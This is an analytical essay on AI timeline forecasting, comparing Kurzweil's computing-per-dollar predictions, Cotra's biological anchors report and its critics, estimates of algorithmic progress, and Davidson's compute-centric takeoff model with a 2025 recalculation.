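In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil wrote that computing per dollar grew 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023, the last year in his data, doubling about every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. In an interview with Science Friday, he gave the latest value as 135 billion cps per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His 2001 formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 80 times as much, and inflation since 2000 explains less than a factor of two of the gap. The 2025 essay *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

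Other accounts give different values for the computation a dollar bought. David Honigmann, reviewing the 2024 book for the *Spectator*, put it at about 48 billion cps, while Kurzweil gave half a trillion in an article for the Next Big Idea Club. Depending on which figure is right, $1,000 bought between a 20th and a 200th of the 10¹⁶ cps that Kurzweil had expected by 2020.

*Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, notes that he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. By the new estimate, $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he had forecast in 2001, but only because he cut the requirement by about as much as the hardware had fallen short.

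The table keeps the original requirement of 2 × 10¹⁶ cps per brain. Its last column starts from 1.35 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000 in 2023.

| Computing power and price | Kurzweil's date (2001) | Doubling every year from 2000 | Doubling every 16 months from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2023 | 2033 |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2040 | 2055 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2056 | 2077 |
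| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2073 | 2099 |

Even a doubling every 16 months may be too fast. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth for AI chips between 2023 and 2025 implies a doubling every 21 months. The gains also depend on the kind of arithmetic. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch and did 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while the RTX 5090 cost $1,999 and does 105 trillion, so 32-bit performance per dollar rose by less than 2% in over two years. Most of the newer card's advertised advantage for AI comes from 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas the older card could do 4-bit arithmetic only on integers.

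Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was more accurate, as Moravec's had been. He expected a machine to reach 10¹⁶ cps around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in late 2011.

### Why training compute can keep growing

Training compute can keep growing even if transistor density grows more slowly, because developers can buy more chips and run them for longer. If chips stopped improving but the number of chips and the length of training runs kept growing at the rates Epoch AI has measured since 2018, training compute would still grow about 2.6x a year, doubling about every nine months.

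Without better price-performance, ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so compute can keep growing only as long as budgets can rise. Kurzweil's $1,000 dates assumed a fixed budget, so they depended entirely on price. A large AI developer can therefore afford what he estimated to be a brain's worth of computing long before a household can. Ten H100 chips reach about 2 × 10¹⁶ cps at their listed speed.

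### The choice of data points

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong suspected in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* that Kurzweil had chosen technologies that fit his law and ignored the rest. Commenters gave counterexamples, including drug discovery, construction costs and aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. Others replied that many technologies improve by a steady percentage for decades, and that Kurzweil's main measure was computing per dollar, which had kept improving after processor clock speeds stalled.

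The counterexamples undermine a general law of technology. A forecast of AI needs only computing to keep getting cheaper, so stalled aircraft speeds do not refute it. But Kurzweil used the general law to explain why computing would keep improving after Moore's law ended, and aircraft show that a technology can plateau without a faster one replacing it.

The choice of computers also affects the trend. Kurzweil's 2001 graph began around 1900, while the one in his 2024 book begins in 1939, which he says makes the machines easier to compare. The later start also leaves out the early decades of slow growth that helped to make the original line curve upwards. He now describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate. *Will our children become cyborgs?* calculates an average doubling time of 18.4 months over eighty years of the newer graph.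 Growth since 2005 has been slightly faster than that average, but much slower than the 11-month doubling that the 2001 formula implies for 2023. The last two points are uncertain because they represent Google's AI chips, which customers can only rent, so Kurzweil had to estimate a price.

### The step from hardware to software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI and proposed to get the software by copying the brain's design. He argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. As AI Impacts points out, this shows that knowledge of the brain was growing quickly, but not that there would be enough of it by the time the hardware was ready. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that the brain would become harder to understand as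 researchers uncovered more of its complexity.

Allen has been closer to the truth on this point. Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but by 2024 the largest complete wiring map of an adult brain was that of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons compared with a human's 86 billion.

AI advanced by a different route, which Kurzweil had also mentioned in 2001. He suggested training large neural networks and predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then work through the world's literature. Language models did roughly that, a few years late. In the 2024 book he argued that neural networks had needed cheaper hardware to succeed, and that computing per dollar grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. This supports the view that cheap computing makes new software possible, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many years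 the software will take.

Kurzweil's other forecasts suggest that he tends to allow too little time. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, volunteers from LessWrong judged 42% of his 172 forecasts for 2009 true and 46% false. Of 105 forecasts for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the forecasts for 2009 that had failed came true by 2020.

### Whether a new technology takes over

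Kurzweil replied to sceptics that an S-curve describes a single technology, while computing as a whole moves from one technology to the next. Four past transitions are some evidence that a new technology will replace a stalled one, but they do not guarantee a fifth and are little help in predicting when it would come. The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that on Kurzweil's own graph, progress was flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up with the trend. That whole period falls within the era of integrated circuits, so progress can pause even without a change of technology.

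Nanotube computers have not replaced silicon. Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional computing, since AI chips now sit beside stacks of memory, and he was right that computers would do far more calculations in parallel. But AI chips are still integrated circuits, and some of their recent gains cannot continue for long. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, for example, took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

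## Cotra's biological anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind but not the computing needed to create one. By 2020, developers were building their best AI systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and training was by far the most demanding single calculation. That year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked instead when a developer could afford to train a system comparable to the human brain.

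*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model trained in 2020 would meet this definition if it made economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled by about 2024. Cotra thought such a model would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. TAI is close to human-level AI, but its definition adds an economic requirement that a capable system might take years to meet.

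Cotra called the report a draft, but it became one of the main sources people used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a survey published in March 2023 found that the report was the second most cited source that people deferred to on this question.

### From brain speed to training compute

Cotra relied on a 2020 study of the brain's computing power by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than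 10²¹ would be needed. Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's original 2 × 10¹⁶ both fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central value and raised it to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, because she thought the neural networks of 2020 were probably less efficient than brains. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person therefore goes through a thousand subjective seconds in each real second.

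To get from running to training, she used this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of data points

The effective horizon is how long, in subjective seconds, the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. They can tell immediately if the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it might take years if the task is running a research project.

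The number of data points depends on the model's size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, Cotra estimated that a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her central estimate of the data needed was 1,700 × parameters⁰·⁸, which comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. With an effective horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is:

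10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this horizon was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible, and that range alone spreads the requirement over nine orders of magnitude.

### The six anchors

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability. Three of them are versions of the calculation above with short, medium and long horizons.

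The short-horizon version covers horizons from one second to about 17 minutes and has a median of 10³¹ FLOP. It would be right if most training compute went into learning to predict what comes next, and the resulting skills carried over to longer tasks. Cotra thought short horizons would be enough to automate much customer service, routine programming and factory work, but she was less sure that they would produce a transformative model.

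Her doubt came from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. She suspected that a transformative model would have to learn how to learn, as animals had over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. The long version therefore uses horizons from about 12 days to 32 years and has a median of 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra treated it as a cautious default, but she saw several ways for researchers to shorten the horizon, such as having people judge each step of a task or breaking long problems into short pieces of reasoning. She gave the most weight to the medium version, with horizons from 17 minutes to 12 days.

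The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but reduces the parameter count to 750 million, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find something equally compact. Cotra was sceptical, because such a model would do millions of operations with each parameter, whereas existing networks did between one and 100. She also had some evidence against it from mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the size of the genome determined the cost of training, a model that learned unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million, and nobody had built one.

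The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain does while growing up. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because AI models need far more experience than people do, and because babies may inherit some of their knowledge, such as what a face looks like. She thought even the resulting 10²⁷ FLOP was too low, because it implied a good chance that a company could have trained TAI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and she expected that some company would already have done so if it were possible.

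Cotra applied the same argument to every anchor. She ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. She also reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. These adjustments raised the median of the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP and hardly changed most of the other medians.

The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this gives:

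10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than natural selection, and gave about an 80% chance that one of the anchors requiring less compute would be enough. Natural selection works through enormous populations and a noisy signal of success. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in a second.

| Anchor | What determines the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
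|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
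| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Summaries of the report differ on these numbers. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's weights. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

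The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, so the median of the whole distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor. This is why, as Alexander notes, removing all the other anchors barely changes the result. The extreme anchors widen the spread of dates but have little effect on the median.

### How the requirement becomes a date

Cotra then estimated the largest training run anyone could afford in each year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest run would rise steeply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years or so, depending on the anchor. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion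 and use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

The date formula gives a good approximation of what follows. The medium-horizon requirement is 75 million times the run expected in 2025. The fall in prices multiplies effective compute by 1.32 a year, rising budgets by 1.41, and algorithms, with a halving time of 2.5 years, by another 1.32. Together they make 2.46x a year:

T = ln(7.5 × 10⁷) / ln(2.46) = 18.1 / 0.90 = 20 years

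That puts the date in 2045. But spending would reach its limit around 2042 and then grow only as fast as the economy, which delays the date to about 2047. In Cotra's full model, each trend also levels off gradually, and the median is 2052. Its probabilities are about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

These are estimates of when a training run would become affordable. TAI could come later if developers ran short of data or struggled to make the model reliable, or sooner if they found a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that the two possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her median for TAI to 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, she described affordable training compute as a proxy for the date TAI arrives.

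*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's model put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 2% on her conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on her aggressive ones. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, later estimated some of the same inputs. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their estimates into the model, the chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so the lower result came from their other inputs. By 2022, however, Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

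### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main inputs. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 system. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

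Cotra also cited evidence that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. She drew too on a 2013 study of six fields by Katja Grace, which Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano thought consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than Hernandez and Brown had found, with halving times of two to three and a half years. Researchers had optimised image classifiers directly against a well-defined benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that readers might reasonably prefer other values.

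Alexander puts Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress at about 1.3x a year and the actual rate at 3.0x. He argues that matching AlexNet, the task in the original study, was easy and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it, while algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. By these figures, Cotra's downward adjustment from the study's 1.7x accounts for less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended her by saying that almost no other study of the subject existed when she wrote.

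It is harder to say whether 1.3x was wrong for a transformative model. The later measurements also use proxies, mostly how well a model predicts text, so Cotra's reason for caution applies to them too. But they cover the kind of model developers were scaling up, which image classifiers no longer were.

### Where 3.6x and 10.7x come from

Alexander took his comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model against measurements from Epoch AI. In those measurements, physical training compute grows 3.6x a year, including the effects of higher spending, cheaper computing and longer training runs. Algorithmic progress contributes another 3.0x, and multiplying the unrounded figures gives 10.7x a year.

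Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x, the same figure he uses for the measured growth of physical compute.

He describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady rate, the two waits are:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years

Counting from 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. The first date is ten years before the 2052 median of Cotra's model. To grow by twelve orders of magnitude by 2052, effective compute would have to increase about 2.4x a year on average, which is close to the 2.46x implied by her trends after 2025. The 3.6x figure therefore overstates the growth rate in her forecast as a whole, and the gap between what she expected and what happened is wider than the retrospective suggests.

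Even on Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from training runs getting longer, which Cotra and Davidson had ignored. Cotra forecast physical compute very well. She expected a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶.

If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which effective compute would have passed in about 2024. World economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, it would reach the short-horizon median around the middle of 2027 and the medium-horizon median near the end of 2030. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model also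 gives 2030.

But nobody can yet say that the original forecast was wrong. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible only by comparison with other forecasts, which currently range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra also defined the target as a world economy growing at 20% to 30% a year. That is a much more demanding test than an AI system that can do most office work, and 2050 remains a defensible date for meeting it.

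### How fast algorithms are improving

Alexander's conclusion depends on the 3.0x figure, and several independent estimates come close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8x improvement per year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues got around 3x from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

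Epoch AI measured how well models predict the next piece of text. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that developers can make a model more useful without improving its predictions, for instance through reinforcement learning (training by reward) or better software around the model. On this view, the 3x figure is too low for the abilities people care about.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The analysis tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On a weighted average across levels, that amount falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or halves every two months. The weights are subjective, and the measure shows how much less compute later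 developers need to repeat what others have already done. A forecast of human-level AI requires the rate of progress at the frontier, where nobody has a finished model to learn from.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the most important innovations save more compute in larger models, and that progress for small models has been several orders of magnitude smaller than earlier estimates implied. The measured rate also depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the rate for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. At that scale, efficiency doubles about every 13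 months instead of every eight, and nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

The finding that algorithmic advances save more compute in larger models offers another explanation for Cotra's error. Hernandez and Brown held performance at AlexNet's level, so their later models needed less and less compute, and they were measuring progress in small models, where gains are slow. The finding also weakens the formula for effective compute, which treats physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent. If the large savings appear only in large models, a slowdown in physical compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

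The last column of the table combines each rate with physical compute growing at the measured 3.6x a year.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Required compute halves every | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as Alexander summarises her | 1.3x | 32 months | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7x | 16 months | 15 |
| Forethought, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9x | 13 months | 14 |
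| Epoch AI, text prediction | 2.8x | 8 months | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices of open models | 3x | 7½ months | 12 |
| Amodei's guess | 4x | 6 months | 10 |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60x | 2 months | 5 |

The estimates for current language models range from 2.8x to 4x, and the waits they imply differ by less than two years. Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in the physical compute used to train language models is 5x. Combined with a 3x gain from algorithms, this shortens the projected wait from 12 years to 10.

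### Yudkowsky on new paradigms

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, which contains the imaginary dialogue with Moravec, attacked Cotra's report. He did not trust the anchors. He also argued that if the methods of 2020 would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones before then, making estimates based on the old methods irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did but offered few numbers. According to the same post, when he did suggest an anchor, he placed the computing needed for training between that of a human childhood and that of the whole of evolution. Cotra's values for those two are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

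Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the essay attacked assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build TAI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods, or that her compute estimates established when TAI would arrive.

Another answer is that the model already includes new ideas. Alexander's 2022 post uses the game of Go as an example. A program could in principle play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, but this would take an absurd amount of compute. Any cleverer method reduces the compute needed, so it counts as algorithmic progress. But Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress is smooth and slow. A discovery that cut the compute requirement by six orders of magnitude in one year would fit her definition and still make her forecast wrong.

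Alexander thinks no such discovery had happened by 2026. The nearest candidate, introduced in 2024, is having models do much more computing before they answer, but he considers its effect too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion, because forecast dates have moved earlier. But they moved because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, a possibility Yudkowsky had thought less likely to matter.

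### Nostalgebraist on Moore's law

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, argued that the report's detail about brains and worms concealed one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any computing requirement, including enough to rerun evolution.

If the price of computing stopped falling in 2025, Cotra's model would not reach its central requirement by 2050. In 2050, 1% of American GDP would be around $500 billion, which would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2025 prices. The medium-horizon anchor would require 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, even if better algorithms had made training a thousand times more efficient by then.

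Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the report is useful if a reader accepts this one. Calculating when a trend will reach a target is different from assuming that it will. The assumption has also held up so far. Cotra expected computing per dollar to grow 1.32x a year, and Epoch AI measured 1.49x for AI chips between 2023 and 2025.

The objection is also much weaker if algorithms improve 3x a year. Twenty-five years at that rate would multiply efficiency by almost 10¹², enough to meet the medium-horizon requirement with the same amount of computation as the 2025 training run. Cotra's forecast depended on cheap hardware because she assumed so little algorithmic progress.

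Nostalgebraist pointed out, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also says that she put most of her effort into the compute requirement and much less into prices, algorithms and spending. Those three inputs set the growth rate, so more research on them would have helped most. The lifetime and evolution anchors give dates 33 years apart at a growth rate of 2.46x a year, but less than 13 years apart at 10.7x.

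### Hobbhahn on overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model included too little uncertainty. Cotra had spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude but used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Readers could assume the wide distribution of dates covered all her uncertainty, but it left out the possibility that the trends were wrong. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, which is correct on current estimates.

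Cotra had partly anticipated the problem. She said which inputs she trusted least, published aggressive and conservative versions of the forecast, and gave readers a spreadsheet for trying their own values. But separate scenarios do not show how likely each one is, and her best guess still put only about 8% probability on a date before 2030. Of the three critics, Hobbhahn identified the fault most precisely, though he wrote two years later and had more data. Replacing the single values with distributions would have shown how strongly the date depended on algorithmic progress and given early dates more weight, even if no one knew the right rate.

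### Reading the report as a latest date

Karnofsky defended the method differently. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he accepted many of the criticisms but called it the most informative forecast of TAI he knew. He explained why in a later article, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which uses the report to set a limit on how late TAI could plausibly come.

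The reasoning is that training one huge model on enormous amounts of data is a crude and expensive way to build TAI, but one that developers can use once they can afford it. If someone finds a better method first, TAI comes sooner. Epoch AI therefore calls the date at which such a model becomes affordable a "soft upper bound". On this reading, a median around 2050 was a reason to take earlier dates seriously, and Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods supports the report instead of undermining it.

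The bound fails if the trends stop early, if developers run out of suitable data, if governments restrict large training runs, or if a network of the assumed size turns out not to be enough. Cotra's own model gives a 22% chance that the compute will still be unaffordable in 2100. Interpreting the estimate as a latest date protects the report from most criticism of its median, because any earlier date is consistent with it. This interpretation also makes the report much less useful to someone choosing between planning for 2030 and planning for 2045.

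Such a bound depends mostly on the evolution anchor, the highest of the six. Cotra gave about a 90% probability that this much computing, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that her total includes the animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. A rerun of evolution would have to simulate food, predators, weather and terrain in enough detail for intelligence to be useful, and this could take far more computing than storing text or running a video game. The 10⁴¹ FLOP would then be too low for an upper limit. Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

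## Davidson's model of partial automation and its 2025 recalculation

The growth rates in Cotra's model do not depend on what AI can do. But a system well short of human level could write research code or help design chips, which would raise those rates before the forecast date. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback to her framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI programmed the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change its inputs.

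The model's target is AI that could automate all cognitive tasks in the economy, meaning any work people do with their brains or could do remotely. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if replacing people would be profitable, companies could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to run all the copies. The percentage therefore includes tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not companies have started using it for them.

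### How partial automation changes the growth rate

The model runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from algorithmic efficiency, price-performance and spending, and from that the share of tasks AI can perform. That share determines how much AI adds to research on algorithms, research on chips and the economy as a whole, and so how much effective compute is available at the next step.

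Suppose AI automates half the tasks in a field of research. The researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, which doubles the effort on each remaining task. If AI at least matches that effort on the automated tasks, the field does twice as much research. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI may do far more work than is needed to match people, because developers can run many copies of a system, but the tasks that still need people limit how much the extra work helps. With Davidson's preferred value for this bottleneck, the multiplier can't exceed 1/(1 − x)³.

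Automating 2.5% of research tasks would therefore increase the research done by only 3% to 8%. Automating 20% would multiply it by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Some of the gain disappears because discoveries get harder to make. Davidson estimated that doubling cumulative spending on algorithm research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also assumed that investment would surge once AI could automate 6% of tasks, because investors and governments would by then see AI's value.

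Effective compute now curves upwards on a logarithmic scale instead of following a straight line. With Davidson's best guesses, AI would take about 12 years to go from automating 20% of tasks to all of them if it didn't help with research or production, and about five years if it did.

### The effective-compute gap

The effective-compute gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks to the amount needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude. Another two orders of magnitude separate 1% from 20%, for a total of six between 1% and full automation. The thresholds below come from the formula in the model's code, assuming that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP.

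| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Just above zero | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is weak, as Davidson acknowledged. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%, which gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated from brain size and got a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so he estimated that a brain ten times larger would gain 120, which he thought would be enough to cross the gap. He called this extrapolation heroic. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude.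 But if AI could learn the easiest 20% of tasks from feedback within seconds and the hardest only from feedback after months, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap brings the date forward. AI that can do 20% of the tasks would need less compute, so it would arrive sooner and have longer to speed up the rest of the work.

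Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. For the compute requirement he used Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold because full automation is a harder target than transformative AI. The median date was 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. The runs gave a 10% chance of full automation before 2030 and a similar chance that it would come after 2100. The interactive version, which uses a single best guess for each input, gave 2040.

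### What the 2025 recalculation changed

John Crox, whose figures Alexander used in his retrospective on Cotra, changed two sets of inputs to Davidson's model in 2025. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x, based on Epoch AI's measurements of physical compute and algorithms. This change alone moved the model's predicted date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

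Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI could already do. On Davidson's original scale, even Grok 4 could have automated almost nothing, although its training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Crox assumed that the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated their training at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, although he had to infer the figure for o1 from the price OpenAI charged. On that assumption, full automation would need about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, one five-thousandth of the original requirement. With the original growth rates, this brought the date to 2032.

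| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original best guesses | 2040 |
| Effective compute growing about 12x a year | Late 2034 |
| AI automating 2.5% of research tasks in 2024 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Mean of Crox's three scenarios | 2030 |

Separately, the first change saves five or six years and the second saves eight. Together they save only eleven or twelve, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

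The 2.5% is a guess supported by two checks, both too rough to distinguish 1% from 5%. On one set of research engineering tasks, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. Crox also thought a researcher earning $500,000 a year would probably pay at least $500 a month for AI help with core tasks, which is 1.2% of the salary.

The calculation also combines Crox's 2.5%, which is for AI research, with six orders of magnitude for tasks across the economy, which Davidson expected to be harder to automate. Crox acknowledged that research would be automated a year or two before other work. He expected this to cancel out part of an opposite error, because his scenarios ignored AI's help to researchers until the last year or so.

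Those scenarios assume different amounts of slowing. In the central one, growth in physical compute falls from about 4x to 2.5x a year by 2030 as training runs become too expensive, algorithmic progress also slows, and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. The conservative scenario starts from 1% automation, widens the distance from 1% to 100% to eight orders of magnitude, and cuts growth much further, which puts full automation in 2035. The aggressive scenario starts from 10%, reduces that distance to 4.5 orders of magnitude, and has no slowdown, which puts full automation at the end of 2026.

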